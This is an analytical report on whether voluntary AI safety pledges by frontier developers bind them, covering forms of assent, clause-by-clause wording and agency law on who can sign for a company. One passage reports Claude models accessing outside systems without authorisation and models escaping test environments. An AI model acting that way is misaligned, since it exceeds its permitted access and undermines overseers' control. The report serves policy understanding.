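# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments bind the companies behind them, and who can sign

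## What a joint safety commitment is and the ways it can bind

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a promise about safety that no law required the company to make. It is a joint, or cross-lab, commitment when several AI developers make it together or each make it on the same terms. These commitments usually cover testing models before release, giving outside inspectors access, and halting work on a model that proves too dangerous. Since 2023, G7 leaders, the White House, the French presidency and King Charles III have sponsored such texts. Some companies showed their agreement by signing, while others supplied a supportive quotation or sent people to a reception.

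The companies are frontier AI developers, or "frontier labs", which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes as companies at the forefront of AI. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia often appear on the same documents.

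### Why rivals make promises together

Caution slows a developer down, and its rivals can use the time it loses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that commercial incentives drive a "race to the bottom". As ABC News pointed out, any leading lab could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but competition has produced part of the recent progress. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning very large share offerings, although OpenAI had put its own off for the year.

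Two developers may each have to decide whether to hold a new model back for two months of testing. If only one waits, the other sells its model in the meantime. If both wait, neither gains on the other. How much a joint promise can achieve depends on what each developer wants most. If each would rather test than race, provided the other tests too, the obstacle is mutual doubt, and a clear public promise with some way of checking it may be enough. If each would most like to race ahead while the other waits, both have a reason to sign and a reason to cheat, so the promise needs a penalty for breaking it. It is hard to tell from outside which case fits the AI industry, and chief executives have an interest in sounding willing to wait in either case.

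A joint commitment also applies only to the companies that join it. Sloan (2024) observed in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* that the safety commitments 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 placed no obligations on competitors that had not joined.

Some executives doubt that safety needs a joint promise. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September 2026 that each company is responsible for deploying its own models safely, and he opposed a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said his company could act on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The exemption matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies that promise together to slow down take a legal risk they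 would avoid by acting alone.

Governments have their own reasons to like voluntary promises, which need no vote in a legislature and let companies in several countries join the same text without a treaty. The G7's leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, as the law firm Hogan Lovells records. After President Trump met technology executives in September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the big developers. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories of that November declaration gave a further argument, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

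Critics have opposed this preference from early on. After Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, a group of participants wrote an open letter arguing that enforceable rules deal with AI's harms better than voluntary measures do. Sloan quotes the letter and notes that President Biden used a statute, the Defense Production Act, to make AI companies share safety test results with the government. Voluntary steps can also come before legislation. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards them.

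### Three senses of "binding"

People who call a safety promise "binding" may mean any of three things, and a promise can bind in one sense but not the others.

A promise is legally binding if a court or regulator can impose a consequence for breach. *Example: a hospital buys an AI model under a contract that promises outside testing, and sues when it learns that nobody ran the tests.*

A promise is internally binding if the company's own board or rules hold the company to it. *Example: a board committee reviews each year whether management has kept a safety promise, and can order a correction.*

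A promise is reputationally binding if breach costs the company trust. *Example: a developer announces outside testing, quietly drops it, and loses customers and recruits when a newspaper finds out.*

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, shows why the senses of "binding" need separating. Trump called it "morally binding". Outlook India took the phrase to mean a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure, and noted that the accord lacks the force of federal law and sets no penalties. The companies did agree to internal reviews, however. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced in December that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. LaCasse's *UK secures latest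 AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* called the same dates binding deadlines and added that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed one. The deadlines may therefore bind internally and reputationally, but the word "binding" does not establish that they bind in law.

A board that adopts a safety rule can usually repeal it, so internal force lasts only as long as the directors want it to, unless someone else has a say in the change. Reputational force depends on people noticing a breach and caring about it. Outlook India cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI developers were doing too little to keep the technology from causing serious harm. That worry could strengthen or weaken reputational force, since people who already distrust a company may punish a broken promise or may have expected nothing better.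 Legal force is the hardest to rule out by reading the promise alone, because a promise with no penalties of its own can still fall under a general law that has them, such as a law against misleading customers or investors.

### Forms of assent, from weakest to strongest

A promise can bind a company only if the company has agreed to it. The forms of agreement below are listed from least to most convincing.

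1. Attending a launch. Presence shows interest and perhaps courtesy. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions in Paris that produced the Paris Call, yet the United States did not sign it, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported.

2. Helping to draft. Drafters influence a text, but they may lose the argument over half its lines. The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III, came out of confidential talks, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) credits "participants from" the large developers with contributing to them.

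3. A supportive quotation. Here a named person speaks in public, usually with the company's press office behind the words. George Osborne of OpenAI said "we welcome" the Dumfries House Principles, and a company can welcome a text without undertaking to follow it.

4. An executive's post. Posts vary more than any other form. When Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, which is a promise of a definite act. Musk replied with "Dario is right", which commits xAI to nothing in particular. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither reply fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

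5. A staff letter. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development, as Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported. A letter of this kind has a fixed text and many names.

6. A list published by a government. An official body states which companies have agreed and to what. The companies have an obvious chance to object if the list is wrong, and silence then counts for something. The wording remains the government's, however, as with the December statement about the White House Accord.

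7. A signed accord. Somebody has put a name to a settled text on the company's behalf, which removes most doubt about whether the company agreed. The White House Accord and the Paris Call are both of this kind.

8. A code with a signature form. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works this way. A form can require the full name of the legal entity, the office that the signer holds and a date, all of which a ceremony may leave vague.

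9. A membership contract. A company that joins an association can take on duties to the association and its other members, and the contract can provide for suspension or expulsion. Developers already have a body that they could use for this: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024.

The order is rough, and the staff letter's place in it is the most debatable. It ranks above a post because it is more deliberate and harder to delete. But employees normally sign for themselves, and a chief executive's post promising a specific action may reveal more about the company's intentions than a letter signed by a thousand engineers.

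The ranking also measures only how sure an outsider can be that a company agreed, not how much it agreed to. Ten companies signed the Paris Call, and signing is a strong form of assent. But Stanciuc noted that the Call contains no shared limits on risk, so a company could in principle promise more in a twenty-word post.

Press reports often don't distinguish between these forms. LaCasse referred to "signatories" of the Dumfries House Principles, but Freedom Bunker reported that no company had formally signed them. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

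### The main pledges, 2023 to December 2026

In the table below, a convenor is the government, charity or other body that brings the companies together and often publishes the text. The White House Accord has two titles. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the title Trump used when he published it, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and the EU code also belong in the same sequence.

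| Date | Pledge | Convenor | Form of assent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers | G7 leaders | Governments issued a voluntary code | Hogan Lovells |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Commitments, Seoul | Governments at the Seoul AI summit | 16 companies signed on to a published text | Sloan |
| July 2026 | Call for a framework able to slow frontier AI | Employees and executives of AI companies | Staff letter with more than 1,100 supporters | Hsiao |
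| September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | None | Chief executive's essay, and another's post in reply | ABC News |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House | Signed accord, six companies | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | President Macron of France | Signed declaration, ten companies and six countries | Stanciuc |
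| 3 December 2026 | Dates for carrying out the White House Accord | White House AI task force | Government statement after a meeting with the six companies | CNA |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation | Drafting, attendance and a supportive quotation | Ditchley Foundation |

### Questions to put to any pledge

What a company has promised usually depends on the verb. "We will not release", "we will aim to" and "we welcome" can all appear under the same headline, but only the first is a promise that a company could plainly be caught breaking.

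The party to a commitment is the legal entity that has taken it on, not the person who signed. That entity can be hard to identify because large developers consist of several companies and names change. Reports in September listed xAI among the six signatories of the White House Accord, while the White House's December statement, according to CNA, named SpaceX.

A company can act only through people. This report calls a person who speaks or signs for a company its representative. Lawyers use the word "agent", but in this field that can also mean an AI system that acts on its own. A representative has actual authority if the company has expressly or implicitly given them the power to commit it. Apparent authority is power that outsiders may reasonably infer from what the company itself has said or done. If a representative had neither kind of authority, the company can still approve the act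 afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

Those who might be able to enforce a joint safety commitment include the other companies, the convenor, customers, investors and regulators, but sometimes nobody can. The answer can also depend on the date, because a signed commitment applies to its parties only once it enters into force, which may be after the signing.

An external auditor or an embedded evaluator can check whether a company keeps its commitments. An external auditor checks the company's controls against a stated standard and reports on them. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff. According to ABC News, Amodei's proposal would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops.

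## Reading the text to find what is promised and by which company

To work out what a company has promised, a reader can take the text one clause at a time and ask who must act, how firmly the verb binds them, what they must do, by when, for which models, for how long, and whose words these are. Suppose a pledge reads, "The company will aim to have outsiders test its most capable models before release." The company named may not be the one in its corporate group that trains the models. "Will aim to" commits it only to making an effort. The pledge doesn't define a test. The deadline is release, which never comes for a model the company uses only internally, and "most capable" may leave out a cheaper model that is nearly as strong. The pledge has no end date, which could mean that it lasts indefinitely or only as long as the company likes. If the sentence comes from a minister's press release,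 the company can also say that the minister misstated its commitment.

The verb needs the closest reading. A company that says it "will" do something, or "commits to" doing it, breaks its word if it doesn't do it. A company that "aims" to do something promises only to try, and the evidence of whether it tried is usually inside the company. "Intend" describes a state of mind, so the sentence may have been true when written even if the company later changes course. "Should" describes what ought to happen but leaves open whether anyone has undertaken to do it. These distinctions come from ordinary English, and a court would also look at the surrounding words.

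### The 2023 White House commitments

The September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises but names no companies. It refers to "companies making this commitment" in the third person ("Companies intend", "they will ensure"), so a reader needs a second document to learn which companies made the promises. Seven companies had already joined in July 2023. For those seven, the July text is the better starting point because its scope may differ.

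Where a commitment in the September text mentions particular models, it covers only generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) that are "overall more powerful" than the company's own "current most advanced model". "Current" could mean at the time of signing or at the time of each release. Suppose a company's best model scores 50 on some general measure of ability when it signs, and the company later releases a flagship that scores 80, then a cheaper model that scores 65. Under the first reading, the commitments cover both new models. Under the second, they don't cover the cheaper one, because the company already has a better model. Neither reading covers a specialised model that scores 45 overall but is unusually good at biology, although biological risk is one of the dangers the companies promised to test for. Because each company's new models are compared only with its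 own best model, a firm well behind its rivals may also have to test a model that a market leader could release without any such duty.

The companies only "intend" their commitments to last, which is weaker than promising it, and only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether a law on one issue ends all the commitments. A company might argue that a European law, or a law in one American state, had ended its promise, or that a statute on watermarking had ended only the watermarking promise.

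None of the eight commitments has a deadline, and without one the watermarking commitment requires almost nothing. The companies "agree to develop robust mechanisms" that show when audio or visual content comes from an AI system, but each company must mark content only from systems it introduces after developing its watermark. A company that never finished its watermark would never have to mark anything, and nobody could say when it had failed to develop one.

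Some of the other promises are firmer than their headings. Under "Work toward information sharing", the companies commit to establish or join a forum on safety standards, and anyone can check whether they have done so. They also commit to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through prizes, contests or their existing bounty programmes. They "commit to publish" a report for each significant new public release within scope, but say only that the report "should" include the safety evaluations, and for dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure is responsible. In practice, the company itself would decide what is responsible to disclose.

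The commitment to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, applies to "all major public releases", so it does not cover a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use. Red-teaming and information sharing must also be consistent with the company's "contractual obligations". Companies negotiate their own contracts, so they have some control over how wide that exception is. The last two commitments, on research into societal risks and on using AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, are so general that almost any activity would satisfy them.

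### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social network. It is two pages long including a page of signatures, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) both quote the text at length. It has four "layers of controls and audits":

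1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The controls apply during training and deployment, in areas "like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also there to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
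3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

Reporters described these duties with different verbs. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that companies "should" establish the layers, Republic World that they "must" or are "required" to, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* that they are "expected to". The claim that the accord uses "should" throughout looks wrong, because the word does not appear in the passages that Republic World and The Western Journal quote. In those passages, each layer opens with a bare verb (implement, empower, partner, designate), whose force depends on the words that introduce the list. Judging by Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, those words may well include "should". But the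 text closes with a promise to implement the controls and audits: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Even text in quotation marks may not match the signed document. Republic World quotes the companies as monitoring "their models", while The Western Journal quotes each company as monitoring "its models". That difference is harmless, but swapping "will" and "should" would not be, so it is worth checking quotations against the signed document.

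The accord is broader than the 2023 text in some respects. It covers training as well as deployment, so it includes models that are never released, and the quoted passages contain no exemption for models weaker than the company's best. The companies also write in the first person. Their promise does not end when regulation is introduced, because they give it "regardless of whether this is required of companies". However, the accord sets no minimum period, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a broadly favourable assessment, lists the durability of the rules among its unanswered questions.

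The duties leave the companies a good deal of leeway. The companies promise controls meant to ensure that models do not hack, but not that no model ever will. One break-in would therefore be embarrassing but would not by itself prove a breach. The distinction matters in practice. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

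The auditor likewise checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls work as intended. Business Standard points out that the accord sets no common auditor or single testing method. The Cato Institute counts the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the pitfalls of government licensing, but it also lets a company pick a lenient auditor.

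Trump's phrase "morally binding" does not appear in the quoted text. He signed the accord too, but he runs none of the six companies, so his description cannot add a duty to their promise. At most, the phrase makes backing out more damaging to a company's reputation. It may also weaken any later claim that the signatories meant to create legal duties, since people seldom call a promise morally binding when they think a court would enforce it.

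### Who signed, and for which company

Infosecurity Magazine lists the six company signatories as follows.

| Company | Signatory | Office given |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | President |
| xAI | Elon Musk | None |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Chief executive |

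OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is missing from the list, and whether Brockman's signature commits the company depends on the authority OpenAI gave him. The accord's reference to "each of our companies" suggests that the promise was made by the companies. Republic World describes the signatures as "personal", and Zuckerberg wrote afterwards, in a post that The Western Journal reproduces, that "the leaders of every major American lab have committed" to the controls. Taken literally, those descriptions would mean that six individuals made the promise, but the accord's own wording is better evidence.

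It is harder to tell which of Musk's companies made the promise, because the name given changed from xAI in September to SpaceX, his rocket company, in December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that lists SpaceX among the signatories.

The effect of a promise by xAI depends on how the company is related to SpaceX. If xAI is a separate subsidiary of SpaceX, its promise does not ordinarily bind its parent. If the two have merged, the merged company would normally have the obligations of both, and "xAI" on a signature page may be only a brand. If SpaceX took over only the models, computers and staff, the promise could stay with a shell company that no longer trains anything. These are rules of thumb for legal obligations, and it is even less clear what passes to a successor when a promise was never legally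 binding.

Which company made the promise can matter a great deal for the accord's board committee. A committee of SpaceX's board would have different members, with different concerns, from a committee of xAI's board. The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are often managers from the parent, so the subsidiary may have no independent director to appoint to the committee. Google raises the same difficulty because it is a subsidiary of Alphabet, whose board answers to outside shareholders. A sensible reading would put the committee at the parent and the controls wherever the group trains its models, but a company name alone does not establish that.

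### The dates announced in December

Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December 2026. The White House then issued a statement with dates for carrying out the accord, and the passages in CNA use three different verbs. The companies "agreed" that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls. They "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. For the board committee's review by the same date, the verb is only "will aim to". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the year-end list includes roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and that the Frontier Model Forum will now handle communication between the task force and the companies.

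A company without minimum standards on 1 February 2027 would have missed a commitment, but one whose board committee had not met by then could say it had tried. The weaker wording is odd, since holding a meeting is one of the simplest acts on the list. The reason may be innocent, as executives cannot easily promise what independent directors will do. The firmer wording, "committed to", applies to a light duty, because each company can write its own "minimum internal standards" and decide how low the minimum is. Reading the verb without the duty would therefore overstate the commitment.

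Press accounts of the same announcement used different verbs for the companies' promises. Faisal applied "will aim" to all the measures, while CNA quoted it only for the board committee. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had "committed" to hiring an auditor as well as to the standards. As a result, the whole package seems weaker in Faisal's account than in Sputnik's.

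Faisal also found gaps in the timetable. The accord sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit or putting the safeguards fully into practice. The board committee could therefore review compliance in January before any auditor had reported. Faisal also says the accord doesn't define the "critical areas" that companies must monitor, although its examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats) are an obvious guide.

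The White House's December statement differs from the text signed in September in small ways that could matter. The signed text asks the auditor to assess whether the controls work, while the December statement says "to monitor model safety", which sounds like a larger job. The signed text also concerns models that access systems in "unintended" ways, which the December statement changes to "unexpected" ways. Developers who know that a model tends to break out of its test environment may expect it to do so again without intending it, so the December wording might not cover that case. If the White House was only summarising, the signed text should prevail, but if the companies agreed to new terms at the meeting, it might not.

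CNA attributes all the dates to the White House. Semafor, as Political Wire quotes it, reported that company leaders agreed to the deadlines and that the meeting "adds heft" to an accord it called nonbinding. None of CNA, Political Wire and Faisal quotes a company confirming its part or names the companies' representatives at the meeting. The dates are good evidence of what the government understood but weaker evidence of what each company accepted. The year-end announcements could settle much of this uncertainty, since a company that publishes its process with the date attached has adopted that part of the timetable in its own words.

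### Whether the accord asks for less than the labs wanted

Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised doubts about enforcement before the accord was released. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord also falls short of what some of its signatories had asked for. Republic World notes that the White House meeting came after technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development to avoid losing control. Amodei and Altman had promised to admit embedded evaluators, and the July staff letter had asked for a way to slow the work. The quoted passages of the accord contain no duty to slow or pause and no continuing access for evaluators, and they mention legislation only as something that "may make sense"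 over time. The opening statement, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", is close to the position of Huang, who had opposed a coordinated pause.

Zuckerberg answered that the accord was never meant to be the only thing the companies would do. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes him calling it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". His answer is partly convincing, because a text that both Huang and Amodei were willing to sign was unlikely to include a slowdown, and the quoted passages don't release Anthropic or OpenAI from the stronger promises they had made separately. For those two companies, the accord is a minimum, and the promise on evaluators adds to it.

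But "a start" also implies that more will follow, and the record so far is mixed. The December meeting set some dates for the four layers, but the reported terms include no pause and no embedded evaluators. The Cato Institute views the text more favorably, calling the industry's responsibilities "explicit and clear" and placing the uncertainty in the government's role, especially when and how it may intervene. That is fair for the list of four duties but less convincing for their content, because the quoted text doesn't specify how strong a "robust" control has to be.

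### Which clauses an outsider could check

In the table below, "yes" means public information would show whether a company had done what it promised. "Partly" means an outsider might confirm that something exists, but not that it fits the description. "No" means only the company could tell, or almost any conduct would satisfy the wording. The grades apply to the wording, not to the companies' conduct.

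| Text | Clause | Governing words | Checkable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Red-team major public releases | "Commit to" | Partly | Companies can publish results, but they choose the tests |
| 2023 commitments | Establish or join a safety forum | "Commit to" | Yes | Membership is public |
| 2023 commitments | Protect unreleased models from theft | "Will treat" | No | Access records are private |
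| 2023 commitments | Reward outsiders who report flaws | "Commit to" | Yes | The scheme has to be open to outsiders |
| 2023 commitments | Develop watermarking or similar tools | "Agree to develop" | Partly | A tool is visible, but there is no deadline |
| 2023 commitments | Publish a report on each significant new model | "Commit to publish" | Yes | The report exists or it does not, though its contents are harder to judge |
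| 2023 commitments | Research societal risks and support work on great challenges | "Commit generally", "agree to support" | No | Almost any activity would count |
| 2023 commitments | Keep the promises until regulation replaces them | "Intend" | Partly | New laws are public, but "substantially the same issues" is open to dispute |
| September accord | Robust internal controls | "Are committed to" | No | No measure of "robust" |
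| September accord | Internal team to check the controls | "Are committed to" | Partly | A company can name the team, but its power is an internal matter |
| September accord | Independent auditor or evaluator | "Are committed to" | Partly | A name can be public, but "independent" has no test |
| September accord | Independent board committee | "Are committed to" | Partly | Private companies may not disclose it, and the right board may be unclear |
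| December statement | Form a team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to" | Partly | The date is firm, but the company has to disclose the hiring |
| December statement | Announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026 | "Agreed to" | Yes | An announcement is public by nature |
| December statement | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | "Committed to" | No | The company writes them and need not publish them |
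| December statement | Board committee reviews compliance by 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" | No | An effort is enough, and the meeting is private |

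## Checking whether the signatory could commit the company

A signature commits a company only if the signer had the power to act for it, or if the company's own conduct prevents it from denying that power. The text of the White House Accord, for instance, cannot show whether OpenAI had given its president the power to sign. Whether an authorised promise is a contract is a separate question.

American judges often take the rules from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which summarizes judge-made law but is not itself a statute. English judges apply similar rules, and several of the most useful cases are English.

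### Power that the company has given

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Section 142 leaves officers' duties to the bylaws and board resolutions, so a title such as "president" carries no fixed powers under the statute. A president may be free to sign almost anything at one company but need a board vote at another for any promise worth more than $10 million. Outsiders can usually obtain the charter, and listed companies publish their bylaws, but board resolutions and internal limits on signing normally stay private.

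Under the American Law Institute's test, a representative has actual authority if she reasonably believes, based on what the company has conveyed to her, that it wants her to take the step she is taking. The authority is express if the company has spelled out that step. For example, a resolution that reads "the head of policy may sign the attached testing pledge" gives the head of policy express authority to sign only that pledge.

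Authority to take a step is implied if the step naturally goes with the assigned task. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, uses the example of a car repair. A customer who asks a mechanic to fix the brakes doesn't need to say which way to turn the socket, but the request doesn't authorize the mechanic to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Similarly, an instruction to represent a developer at a summit implies authority to negotiate wording, but not obviously authority to hold back the company's main product.

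A board can also give an officer actual authority implicitly, by letting him act over time as if he had it. In the English case *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), Brayhead's chairman was acting as its managing director when he promised to cover an investor's losses. The company later denied that he had authority to do so. Lord Denning held that he had actual authority, implied from the way the board had let him run the business. On that reasoning, a board that has for years let its chief executive announce release policy without a vote may have given him authority to do so. If the board then tells him to make no more safety pledges, he no longer has actual authority to make them.

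### Power that outsiders may infer

Outsiders rarely see these internal arrangements, so the law also recognises apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, the outsider must reasonably believe that the signatory has authority to act for the company, and that belief must be traceable to something the company itself conveyed.

The leading English case, *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), arose from an architects' bill. One of the company's directors, Shiv Kumar Kapoor, behaved as its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that post, and he hired the architects. The other directors knew how he was acting and let him carry on. The Court of Appeal made the company pay. Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to an unauthorised contract, which the judge in the High Court's *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus*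 (2019) restated:

1. Someone represented to the outsider that the representative had authority for this kind of contract.
2. Whoever made that representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, or at least the part of it that the contract concerned.
3. The outsider relied on the representation.
4. The company's constitution did not put the contract beyond its powers.

A company can make this representation through its conduct. When it lets someone occupy a post, it implies that they have the powers that usually go with it. But the representation has to come from the company, so representatives cannot create their own authority by claiming it. For example, a policy head does not gain authority by telling a convenor "I can sign for the company". Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American federal juries, apparent agency "can never arise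 solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

A signatory who lacks authority also cannot get it from a colleague who has none. In a case in the Gibraltar Law Reports, a man who held no office in a company consented to another man confirming a deal in its name. The court held that the first man could neither contract for the company nor present the second as its representative. At most, his consent let the second man agree terms for the company to approve formally.

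### Saying that head office has approved

A representative may make the more modest claim that he cannot approve the deal himself, but that the people with authority to approve it have done so. English judges have reached different results on such claims.

*Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)*, decided by the House of Lords in 1986, arose from a fraud. Mundogas, a gas trading and shipping company, wanted to sell a ship, but the buyers would take it only if Mundogas hired it back for three years. Harald Magelssen, Mundogas's vice-president for transportation and its chartering manager, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the three-year hire. He conspired with a shipbroker, who told the buyers that Magelssen had obtained special approval. Magelssen then signed the hire contract, which the buyers agreed to keep secret from Mundogas's chartering department. When freight rates fell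 in 1982, Mundogas tried to return the ship, and the fraud came out.

The trial judge held Mundogas to the contract. He reasoned that Magelssen had no apparent authority to make it, but that his post gave him apparent authority to report that Mundogas had approved it. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed. They thought it would be odd if an employee who could not bind his employer by falsely saying he had authority could do so by falsely saying he had gone back and obtained it. Lord Keith accepted that a company might tell an outsider to rely on its representative's word that it had given approval, but thought such cases "very rare and unusual". He also rejected the argument that the buyers had had too little time to check with Mundogas. A convenor who collects signatures on the last night of a summit could expect a court to reject the same argument.

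Seven years later, the Court of Appeal decided *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* the other way. The manager in charge of the bank's Manchester branch could not approve a financing facility, but he wrote to First Energy that head office had approved it. Magrath (1993), in *Law Report*, records that the judges treated his letter as an offer that First Energy could accept, and held the bank to the resulting contract. Lord Justice Steyn said that the law should protect the reasonable expectations of honest people, and that bank customers normally learn of head-office decisions through such letters. The court thought it unrealistic to expect First Energy to check with a managing director in London.

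Pey Woan Lee (2014), in *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent*, calls *First Energy* controversial because an agent who reports an approval that never happened may be authorising themselves. This objection is good where the company has only employed the person, but weaker where it habitually announces its decisions through them, since the outsider then relies on the company's own practice. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, accepted in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012) that a person may have authority to communicate a decision without authority to make it.

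The remedy may be smaller, however. The judge in *Stavrinides* thought that someone who relies on a person's apparent power to make a deal can usually enforce it, while someone who relies only on apparent power to report a decision can generally recover just the losses caused by that reliance. A rival that postponed its own model because of a false report about another developer's safety pledge might therefore recover the cost of waiting, but could not necessarily make that developer wait too.

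### When the promise is out of the ordinary

Under the most widely cited American rule, a company's president can bind it to contracts in the ordinary course of business but not to "extraordinary" ones. The Second Circuit's *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959) shows how debatable that distinction can be.

In 1920 Jenkins Brothers was buying a factory from the Crane Company and badly needed experienced staff. Bernard Lee had worked at Crane for 13 years and did not want to lose his pension rights. He later testified that Farnham Yardley, the president and chairman of Jenkins, had promised him a pension of up to $1,500 a year from the age of 60, "regardless of what happened". Nobody wrote the promise down. Jenkins dismissed Lee in 1945, when he was 55, and he sued ten years later. By the time of the trial, Lee was the only surviving witness to the conversation.

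Lee lost because the majority thought that Yardley had promised him only credit for his years at Crane. The judges also considered whether Yardley would have had authority to promise the full pension, but their remarks on that question did not decide the case. Two of the three judges thought that a jury could reasonably have found apparent authority. Judge Hand would have let a jury decide whether to believe Lee about the promise, but he didn't think a president could make a contract that lasted for an employee's life.

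The majority said apparent authority depended mainly on the facts. They listed the nature of the contract, the officer who made it, how the company usually did business, its size and number of shareholders, the circumstances, the reasonableness of the terms, the sums involved and who the other party was. They added that some decisions matter so much to a company that outsiders would expect the board or even the shareholders to make them.

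A promise to delay a flagship model looks extraordinary on several of these tests. If a new model would bring in $20 million a day, a 90-day delay would postpone or lose $1.8 billion in sales, and customers might move to a rival in the meantime. Lee's pension, by comparison, would have cost Jenkins at most $1,500 a year. Such promises to delay are also rare, so an outsider can't point to a settled practice of chief executives making them.

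Delaying a model by three months is an ordinary management decision, which a chief executive can make and then reverse a week later. Promising outsiders a delay goes further because it gives up the company's freedom to reverse the decision. The length of the promise matters too. The Second Circuit noted that judges had refused to enforce lifetime employment contracts because they restricted future boards, created very large liabilities and ran for indefinite periods. A promise to hold back every future flagship model raises all three concerns, while a promise to hold back one named model for 90 days may raise only the concern about the size of the liability, so a chief executive's signature is much more likely to be enough for the shorter promise.

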